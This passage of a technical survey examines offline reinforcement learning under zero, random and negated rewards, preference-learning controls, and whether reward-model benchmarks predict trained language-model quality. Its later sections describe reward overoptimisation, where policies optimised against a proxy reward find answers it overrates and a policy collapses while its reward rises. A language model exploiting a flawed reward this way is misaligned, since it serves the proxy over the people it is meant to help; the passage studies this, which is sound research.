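where G is the reward that followed in the recording, V(s) is the reward that usually follows from state s, and λ controls how much the difference matters. If every reward is zero, G and V(s) are zero too, every action has a weight of 1, and the policy copies the recordings.

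The hopper's average reward is positive, so giving it at every step favours staying upright, as any per-step bonus would. This constant reward produced higher scores than a constant reward of zero on all five hopper datasets. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes never end early, neither constant was consistently better.

### Tasks that depend on the reward

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets: the two mazes, a traffic task in which the policy controls cars merging on to a highway, the random half-cheetah data and a simulated kitchen. They concluded that rewards matter most when the recordings show random behaviour or many different goals. If all the recordings show an expert, copying them is enough.

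Their results with learned rewards show why the selection is useful. They rescaled returns so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. With scripted labels and their best way of choosing pairs, learned rewards led to scores of 103.0 on halfcheetah-medium and 86.4 on maze2d-medium. But policies trained with a reward of zero scored 95 on halfcheetah-medium and −11 on maze2d-medium. The maze2d-medium result is therefore much better evidence that the policy learned something from the labels, even though the score is lower.

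Shin and colleagues also built new tasks in which no recording shows the full desired behaviour. In one, the ball should take a detour around a forbidden region of the maze. The policy learned to do this from 25 actively chosen comparisons. Other tasks use an open maze, where the recordings show the ball moving between random points. There, the policy must learn from preferences to orbit in either direction, trace a digital "2" or a "Z", or stay near the top. One of the researchers taught it the counter-clockwise orbit by labelling comparisons.

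In an experiment with a pole hinged to a cart, researchers recorded 1,000 runs of 200 steps under a random controller, then used different preferences to train one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counter-clockwise. The pole was upright and in view for 23 steps per run in the recordings and 111 under the balancing policy. Clockwise steps rose from 71 to 128 under the clockwise policy, and counter-clockwise steps rose from 72 to 190 under the counter-clockwise policy. Both spinning policies learned from the same recordings, so copying or staying close to the data can't explain why they turned in opposite directions.

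### Sufficient data or a weak algorithm

The 0% for halfcheetah-expert is weak evidence that expert recordings make the reward unnecessary, because AWR did poorly on them even with the true reward. Its return was only 467.8, compared with 4,096.0 on recordings from a half-trained policy. When an algorithm already fails with the true reward, an uninformative reward has little room to reduce its return further.

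The appendix tests three other algorithms. On the expert data, BEAR, which keeps the policy within the range of recorded actions, returned 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward. A capable algorithm therefore does nearly as well without an informative reward, and the original conclusion was right even though AWR's result was poor evidence for it. With the true reward on the same data, CQL returned 258, and BCQ, which, like BEAR, restricts the policy to familiar actions, returned 64.

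For many other datasets, the answer depends on the algorithm. The appendix divides the loss by the size of the true-reward return instead of by the range of returns, which can make a tiny difference look huge. BCQ on halfcheetah-random returned −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the average, and the appendix lists this as a degradation of 133.9%. Applying the main formula to all four algorithms gives these percentages:

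| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3 | 80.8 | 31.7 | 75.0 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 71.5 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 25.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 96.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 72.9 |
| hopper-random | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 47.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

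Only the smaller maze passes the 20% threshold with every algorithm. The half-cheetah replay data, which Shin and colleagues left out, would be an excellent test with CQL. BEAR's zeros on the larger maze and the traffic task again reflect failure, since it earned lower returns with the true reward than a random policy did.

The half-cheetah dataset that the researchers kept is a poor test with AWR, because the scores from training with the true reward and with zero reward differ by less than half a point out of 100 on D4RL's normalised scale. With CQL, they differ by 27 points.

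The kitchen task is also a doubtful choice. Its printed scores are 0.3 with the true reward and 0.3 with zeros, which give a degradation of 0%, not the listed 25%. Rounding may be responsible, because 0.333 and 0.25 can both round to 0.3 and would give 25%. But rounding can't explain the 16.7% degradation listed for a related dataset, kitchen-mixed, where the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3.

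### Results with random and negated rewards

Zeros and averages contain no information about the task, but they don't mislead either. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) also tested a misleading reward. They trained five algorithms on zeros, on random numbers between 0 and 1, and on the true reward with its sign reversed. In all, they trained about 16,000 policies on 15 D4RL datasets of walking, hopping and running robots and 15 Meta-World tasks.

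One of the algorithms, adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), evaluates a policy with a deliberately pessimistic estimate that is still consistent with the data. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with every wrong reward than with the true one. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over ten runs, for ATAC and two more widely used algorithms. The "falls removed" column shows results with the true reward but without the recorded steps in which the robot falls. The researchers also removed these steps whenever they used a wrong reward for the hopper or the walker.

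| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
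| hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium, CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

Imitation scored 53.3 on hopper-medium and 26.7 on the hopper replay data, so copying the data can't account for ATAC's results. ATAC's policies trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for nearly the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for its policy trained on the true reward and an average of 457 for the runs in hopper-medium.

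On the replay data, ATAC's performance depended heavily on the reward. For CQL and IQL, the comparison is misleading because removing the falls ruined their policies even with the true reward. CQL's score dropped from 79.7 to 4.4, so its low scores with wrong rewards don't show that it needs a good one.

### Why a pessimistic policy stays upright

Li and colleagues attribute the high scores to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. In their example, a small grid world, reaching a key earns 1 point and touching lava loses 1 point. The recorded data include both good and bad attempts. Any attempt that touched lava ended early, while an attempt that reached the key could stay there indefinitely.

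The algorithm in this example subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of each action, where $n is the number of times the action appears in the data from that position. It also treats whatever might follow the end of a short recording as the worst possible outcome. It learned the same policy of going to the key whether the rewards were zero, random or negated. Imitation failed because it copied the bad attempts along with the good ones.

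The same mechanism can keep a hopper upright even when the reward penalises every step. Suppose the negated reward is −3 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying upright for ever is then worth

$$\frac{-3}{1-0.99} = -300.$$

Suppose also that the data contain no falls and that the algorithm values the unknown state after a fall at −600, twice as bad as the worst continuation under this reward. Falling after 50 steps then has a total value of −482 (−119 from the steps and −363 from the discounted value of the unknown state), which is lower than the value of staying upright.

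If the recordings included falls and marked them as the end of the episode, nothing would follow a fall, and the same plan would be worth only −119. Falling immediately would score even higher. The negated-reward result therefore depends on removing the falls. Li and colleagues note that if the falls were kept, a policy could fall over and still stay within the recorded behaviour.

### Conditions on the data

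The theory describes the algorithm as solving a constrained problem. Let c(s,a) be 1 if the data never contain action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and V is the discounted total that policy π collects. In other words, the policy maximises the given reward without leaving the recorded behaviour, now or later. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

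The proof relies on how pessimistic algorithms treat missing data. They have to do well under every reward function that agrees with the dataset on the behavior it covers, including one that heavily penalizes behavior it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms meet this requirement, but they don't prove it for IQL or CQL.

Staying close to the data leads to a good policy only if the data have what the researchers call a positive bias. A dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for any reward in a chosen set, every policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. (The full definition allows a slightly larger shortfall for approximate solutions.) The data must also include the states and actions that the best policy would use.

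Expert recordings satisfy the definition if the expert is optimal, because the only way to stay within the data is to follow the expert. Another source is length bias, meaning that longer runs are also better. In hopper-medium, a run's score is almost proportional to its length because runs end when the robot falls. The replay data have less of this bias because they include many ways to stay upright, some of them slow. Half-cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their quality. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored about 43 with wrong rewards, roughly what imitation achieves, and 14 points more with the true reward.

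A separate experiment partly supports the claim that pessimistic policies stay within their data. Li and colleagues took recordings of 16 simulated safety tasks, removed every step that incurred a safety cost, and trained ATAC on the rest. Its policies stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, but on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, their costs were about three to six times the limit. The theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which these tasks suggest can be considerable.

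### The robot-arm tasks

The Meta-World results depend on a different kind of length bias. For each task, the researchers recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They changed the environment so that runs ended on success, while unsuccessful runs lasted 500 steps. Success was treated as a state where the agent could safely stay forever, whereas the data for an unsuccessful run stopped at its last step.

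The true reward in these experiments is between −1 and 0 per step, so the negated reward is never negative and favours long failures over quick successes. ATAC trained with the wrong rewards still generally matched or beat imitation. When the true reward was replaced with the negated one, CQL's success rate rose from 88% to 94% in button-press but fell from 82% to 0% in door-open.

These results do not necessarily apply to preference-learning papers that use Meta-World. In the original environment, all runs last 500 steps, whether or not they succeed, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. Imitation is still an important comparison there because it often beat offline reinforcement learning, even when offline reinforcement learning used the true reward.

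The researchers chose settings using the true reward, which makes the wrong rewards look somewhat more useful than they would be in practice. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four settings for most algorithms, including different degrees of pessimism, kept the one that scored best on the true task, and trained ten new policies with it. The high scores show that a negated reward can lead to a good policy under the right settings, but someone without the true reward might not find those settings.

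### A score for bias in the data

Li and colleagues propose estimating a dataset's bias from the worst of the three policies trained on wrong rewards:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

Here J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies. If the worst policy has a return of zero, the score is 1. If its return equals the estimated best return, the score is infinite, which happened with ATAC on the expert data for the hopper and the walker.

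With normalised scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, ATAC's worst result on hopper-medium is 91.5, which is 8.5 below the best, so the estimated bias is 100/8.5, or about 12. On the replay data, it is 1.9. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data, and with CQL it is only 1.6 on hopper-medium.

The bias score suits someone who has no reliable reward and wants to know how badly training could go. It is less useful for choosing a benchmark, where any bad reward that might score well is a concern. CQL's bias score on hopper-medium is low because training with random rewards scored 36.9, but training with the negated reward scored 89.0, higher than training with the true reward. Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage handles this better because it uses the score from the best alternative reward instead of the worst, although they did not test negated rewards.

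### Controls for a learned reward

Matching the true reward's score on a task such as hopper-medium is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. With ATAC, one would expect a score of 90 from accurate labels, reversed labels or no labels at all. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored between 53 and 63 on this dataset with every wrong reward and 57 with the true one. The nine-dataset average that Yuan and colleagues report for crowdsourced rewards includes hopper-medium.

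A benchmark can expose the problem by reporting results with zero, random and negated rewards alongside results with the true and learned rewards. These controls need no human labels, only more computing time. A benchmark needs more than one of them because a single control can mislead. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL scored higher with zero rewards than with the true reward, which alone would suggest that the reward is irrelevant. But the negated reward cut the score to 42.4, presumably because it favoured the mediocre runs over the expert ones. On hopper-medium, CQL's score fell by 30 points with zero rewards but did not fall with negated ones.

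The comparison should also include imitation. For AWR, imitation is the same as training on all-zero rewards, but for ATAC on hopper-medium, their scores differ by 41 points.

The controls also need the same data processing and tuning effort as the method under test. Otherwise, a difference such as the missing falls could be mistaken for an effect of the reward. A reward model trained on shuffled preference labels would be another useful control. Its rewards would be similar in scale and smoothness to those learned from the real labels, which matters because some offline algorithms are sensitive to scale.

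If the controls score nearly as well as the true reward, the gap between them is too small to rank learned rewards. On halfcheetah-medium with AWR, the gap is 112 points of return out of about 4,100. Chance variation between three runs could make a learned reward seem to recover all of that gap, or twice as much.

### Choosing diverse data instead

The other way to avoid the problem is to choose data where staying close to the recordings does not solve the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (June 2026), Yang, Hsu and colleagues moved their main experiments from D4RL to the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, citing the survival instinct as their reason. Their recordings come from ExORL, a dataset collected by a policy that sought out unfamiliar states and had no task to perform.

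Yang and colleagues tested 16 tasks with four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a point that moves to a corner. For each task, a script labelled 2,000 pairs of segments by comparing their true returns. It labelled a pair a tie when the difference was small, except for the point, where it always marked one segment as better.

They were testing a new method, FB-PbRL, which has no separate reward model:

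1. Two networks learn from the recordings, without rewards, to predict which states a policy will visit later. The policy takes a vector z as an extra input, and different values of z produce different behaviour.
2. The networks convert each labelled segment into a vector of the same kind. The program searches for a z that is more similar to the preferred segments than to the rejected ones.
3. Further training adjusts the networks, the policy and z together, using both the recordings and the preferences.

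With the networks fixed, the search in the second step is a convex problem, so it has no local optima that fall short of the best solution. The table gives the average return for each body, out of a maximum of 1,000. The comparison methods include Shin and colleagues' own, and two of the five could choose which pairs to have labelled.

| Body | Best of five earlier methods | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, further training |
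|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The paper lists 344.7 for the cheetah with search only, but the four cheetah task scores average 424. The full method scored above 900 on seven of the 16 tasks, although the paper claims more than half.

The choice of tasks provides some of the protection that wrong-reward controls would. The cheetah data are the same for walking forwards and backwards, and FB-PbRL scored 920 and 983 on these tasks. No policy that ignored the preferences could do well at both. Giving the preferences no weight in the further training led to worse results on the two tasks reported, walking with the two-legged and the four-legged robot.

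The scores of the earlier methods are harder to interpret. On the walker, all five averaged between 233 and 254, although they learn from preferences in quite different ways. Their learned rewards may have been equally poor, or their policy training may have made such poor use of exploratory data that even the true reward would have led to a similar score. The main comparison includes no runs of these methods with true, zero, random or negated rewards, which could have distinguished the two explanations. Diverse data remove the advantage that a bad reward gets from skilled recordings, but they can also keep a good reward from producing a high score, as AWR did on the expert half-cheetah.

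A second comparison used the true reward, but with different methods. Five methods that, like FB-PbRL, learn from recordings without rewards received 10,000 steps labelled with the true reward, while FB-PbRL received 2,000 preference pairs drawn from 10,000 steps. FB-PbRL averaged 645 on the cheetah and 826 on the four-legged robot, compared with 626 and 619 for the best of the others. It was behind on the walker (699 against 720) and the point (501 against 671). FB-PbRL also had further training for each task, so its lead on the four-legged robot does not necessarily mean that preferences were more informative than rewards.

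Exploratory data can still lack the behaviour a task requires. FB-PbRL averaged a return of 6 when the goal was for the point to reach the bottom-right corner, compared with 927 when the goal was the top-left corner. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the recordings, which rarely include visits to the bottom-right corner, and to the short labelled segments, which contain little information.

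Their tests with human labels used more familiar tasks. On the Adroit pen task, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on human demonstrations, while DPPO, an earlier method, scored 76.3. On a larger dataset that includes imitations of those demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 89.0 and DPPO scored 75.1. On a Meta-World button task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE, another earlier method, 70.0%. These two results are indistinguishable, since the standard deviations were about nine points over five runs. The pen recordings show people doing the task, so the imitation and wrong-reward controls are more important for the pen scores than for the scores on exploratory data.

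## Whether reward-model scores predict the trained language model

A reward-model benchmark tests answers that its designers chose in advance. Best-of-N sampling and PPO search for answers that the reward model scores highly, so they also find the ones it overrates. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand is flawed and it scores those answers above all others. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet it picks a flawed answer 1.6% of the time when choosing the best of 16, and 63% of the time when choosing the best of 1,000. PPO can make the problem worse, because each update makes the language model more likely to produce such answers.

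Overoptimisation occurs when a higher learned reward comes with worse behaviour by the standard the reward was meant to represent. A reward model's accuracy score can't show how far a language model can be optimised against it before that happens.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take many labels, because people would have to judge new answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the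 gold model.

The two scores rose together at first. With further optimisation the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score levelled off and then fell.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, a formula gives it directly:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed the curve

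$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls (this is not the KL penalty β of the earlier sections). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would be 0.90 at N = 16, peak at 1.00 near N = 147, then drop to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

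PPO followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, and moved much further from the starting model for the same gain. Two different methods at the same KL may therefore have optimised by different amounts. Adding a KL penalty to PPO acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

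Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected true quality of an answer with proxy score x is then

$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the gold scores and the proxy's errors have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an average gold score of 1, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an average gold score of 2. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average. A falling gold score therefore requires a different kind of error, such as rare answers that the proxy greatly overrates.

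Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also compared proxies that differed in size and training data but had the same loss on held-out pairs. They expected these proxies to withstand optimisation equally well and found weak evidence that they did. This is encouraging for held-out tests, but in this experiment the same gold model labelled the training and test pairs and judged the final answers. Public benchmarks are usually labelled differently from the training data, and their answers usually differ from the policy's.

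Direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold score and finds that the PPO curve fits them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop overoptimisation.

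### How far a preference dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

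The number of answers in the dataset that suit the prompt sets the second limit. M pairs contain at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are suitable, and the best of n normally distributed values is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, n is about 600, so log n is 6.4 and the largest possible gain is 3.6σ. Allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 can't raise this limit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it to only 3.8σ.

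In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm growth explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains. The bound is less useful for setting the KL limit of a real training run, because the theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about unlabelled answers. Reward models are trained because neural networks do generalise from one answer to similar ones.

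### Training nine models and asking voters

Gold models make overoptimisation easy to study, but they can't be used to measure whether people would like the trained language model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether their benchmark, PPE, predicts this. PPE has 12 metrics and covers 12 domains. Seven metrics use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other five use 2,555 questions with known answers, each answered 32 times by the same language model.

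To find out which metrics matter, the researchers put nine reward models through the same procedure:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored the answers. Its top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the researchers drew the rejected one from a random place in its ranking. They used the same places for every reward model.
3. DPO trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.
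4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the questions with known answers and the Arena score of the language model trained with it. The untrained Llama scored 1178, and each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy, known answers | Arena score after DPO |
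|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement. The best result was 38 Elo points above the untrained model, which on the usual scale means winning about 55% of votes between the two.

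Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena scores best. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models in the vote data had almost no correlation with those scores. One likely reason is that DPO used answers from a single model. A reward model that detects the style of strong chat models could rank all 20 correctly but fail to pick the best of 16 answers by Llama.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the trained language model's performance better than its average score did. They suggest that training exploits any weak area. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-preference metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted them as well as before.

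The reported correlation between PPE and the downstream results is 0.77, but it is based on only nine reward models, which are few for choosing among metrics. The study compares 49 combinations of metric and category for human preference and 25 for correctness. With nine unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation beyond ±0.67 occurs by chance 5% of the time, so a few of the 74 combinations could reach that level without predicting anything. A single model can also change a correlation substantially. The correlation between the table's two columns falls from about 0.60 to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

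The experiment covers one base model and one training method, DPO on stored answers. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives the policy fewer chances than PPO to find answers that the reward model overrates. In PPE's own best-of-32 tests, many reward models made worse choices on programming questions as the number of attempts they chose from grew.

### RewardBench 2 in use

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2, in which each set of answers has one right and three wrong, on 113 reward models. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. They then scored each reward model by the quality of the answers it ranked first.

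The correlation with the average RewardBench 2 score was 0.87. The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the maths domain predicted results in maths and programming especially well. The Focus and Ties domains were weaker predictors, though none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

A sample of 113 reward models is much better than a sample of nine, but many of the 113 share a base model or training data, so they provide less independent evidence than 113 unrelated models would. The scores also cover a wide range, and it is easier to predict that a poor reward model will do worse than an excellent one than to choose between two good ones.

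Benchmark scores predicted the results of PPO training less consistently. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before preference training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Very poor reward models led to poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to results close to DPO's, and a higher benchmark score within that range brought almost no improvement.

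The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may partly explain the plateau. A policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak, which hides the damage from overoptimisation later in a run.

PPO results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy had different lineages, meaning that they were built from different models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for instance, were a poor match for the Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same original Llama. Some reward models near the top of RewardBench 2 did not improve the policy at all, and a weaker KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Results also fell sharply, though by less, when the reward model was trained on one set of prompts and PPO used another.

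When sampling from the same Tülu model, the benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well across reward models of many lineages. This suggests that a mismatched reward model can still rank ordinary Tülu answers but misjudges the ones that PPO moves towards, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results badly. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

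### Equal accuracy, different training

Accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally. Regret, the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained one, is a better measure of their effect. Suppose five answers have true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and two reward models each rank nine of the ten pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. If the first reverses the two worst answers, its top-ranked answer is still the best, and choosing it gives a regret of zero. If the second reverses the two best, its top-ranked answer is worth 3, and choosing it gives a regret of 7. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether accuracy correlates with the trained policy's performance.

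Two reward models that rank answers identically can still train a policy differently. Malik and colleagues cite *What makes a reward model a good teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the outcome also depends on reward variance, or how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers to a prompt.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a policy gives answer i a probability $p_i$, and a separate adjustable number, called a logit, controls each answer's probability. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is

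$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If three answers are equally likely and one reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, the gradients are −0.33, 0 and 0.33. A second reward model with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 has the same ranking, but its gradients are −0.033, 0 and 0.033. With the same step size, the policy learns a tenth as fast. Best-of-N sampling would choose the same answer with either model, because it uses only the order. That may be one reason why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

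Dividing all of a reward model's scores by their overall spread would remove the difference in this example. This correction matters a great deal when training includes a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, starting from three equally likely answers, the best policy gives the top answer more than 99.9% of the time for the first reward model but only 67% of the time for the second. Researchers who compare unscaled reward models at the same β are therefore also comparing different penalty strengths. Without a KL penalty, the correction might hardly matter, since common optimisers such as Adam already adjust for gradient size, as Gao and colleagues point out.

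Rescaling can't correct every difference between reward models with the same ranking:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Gradient, worst answer | Gradient, middle answer | Gradient, best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.92 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.92 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Both sets of scores have the same order and spread, so normalisation affects them in the same way. But the first set makes the middle answer less likely, while the second makes it more likely.

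Some methods normalise scores separately for each prompt. This helps on prompts where a reward model's scores are closer together than they should be, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. If three equally correct answers score 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01, normalisation turns their scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the policy learns a strong preference among them.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy already gives the worst of the three answers 98% of the time, scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce gradients no larger than 0.03. The same reward model might therefore train one policy quickly and another hardly at all, and a benchmark made of other models' answers can't measure this difference.

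### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models are language models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Lai and colleagues found that two of these with nearly equal accuracy produced very different policies. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3 and were within a point of each other on RewardBench 2 and PPE's preference data. Lai and colleagues used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

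One proposed explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and the trained model's performance is that a reward model can choose the right reply for the wrong reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model prefers the better reply, which is sympathetic, but does so because of its bullet points. A benchmark counts this choice as correct, yet a policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points.

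To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation.

On HelpSteer3, label accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policies' average results, and the fidelity score had one of 0.947. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The paper lists average results for six other policies, which are enough to recalculate the correlations without it:

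| Benchmark | Label accuracy, published | Label accuracy, six policies | Fidelity, published | Fidelity, six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE preference | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Adding a seventh policy with an average score of about 54.8, which is plausible for the policy that collapsed, reproduces five of the six published correlations. For the sixth, fidelity on RewardBench 2, the same calculation gives 0.89, which does not match the published value.

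RRM-32B belongs in the analysis because a benchmark should predict this kind of failure, but a single collapse can't show how often accuracy fails to predict one. Among the six remaining policies, the fidelity score predicts performance only modestly better than accuracy does, and it doesn't predict every change. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 achieved with the original Qwen3-14B.

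The fidelity score also favours the researchers' method, R-Align, which trains reward models to match reference explanations by Gemini 3 Pro. The 14-billion-parameter reward model trained this way did produce the best policy, with an average score of 61.7. Most of that policy's lead over the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B came from two chat tests, WildBench and Arena-Hard, whose language-model judges may also be biased. Gemini 3 Pro has the fewest unsound explanations in the comparison, which is unsurprising because it wrote the references and checked the explanations.

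### When the better answer depends on the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, but on the personal points, the answers written to cover them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

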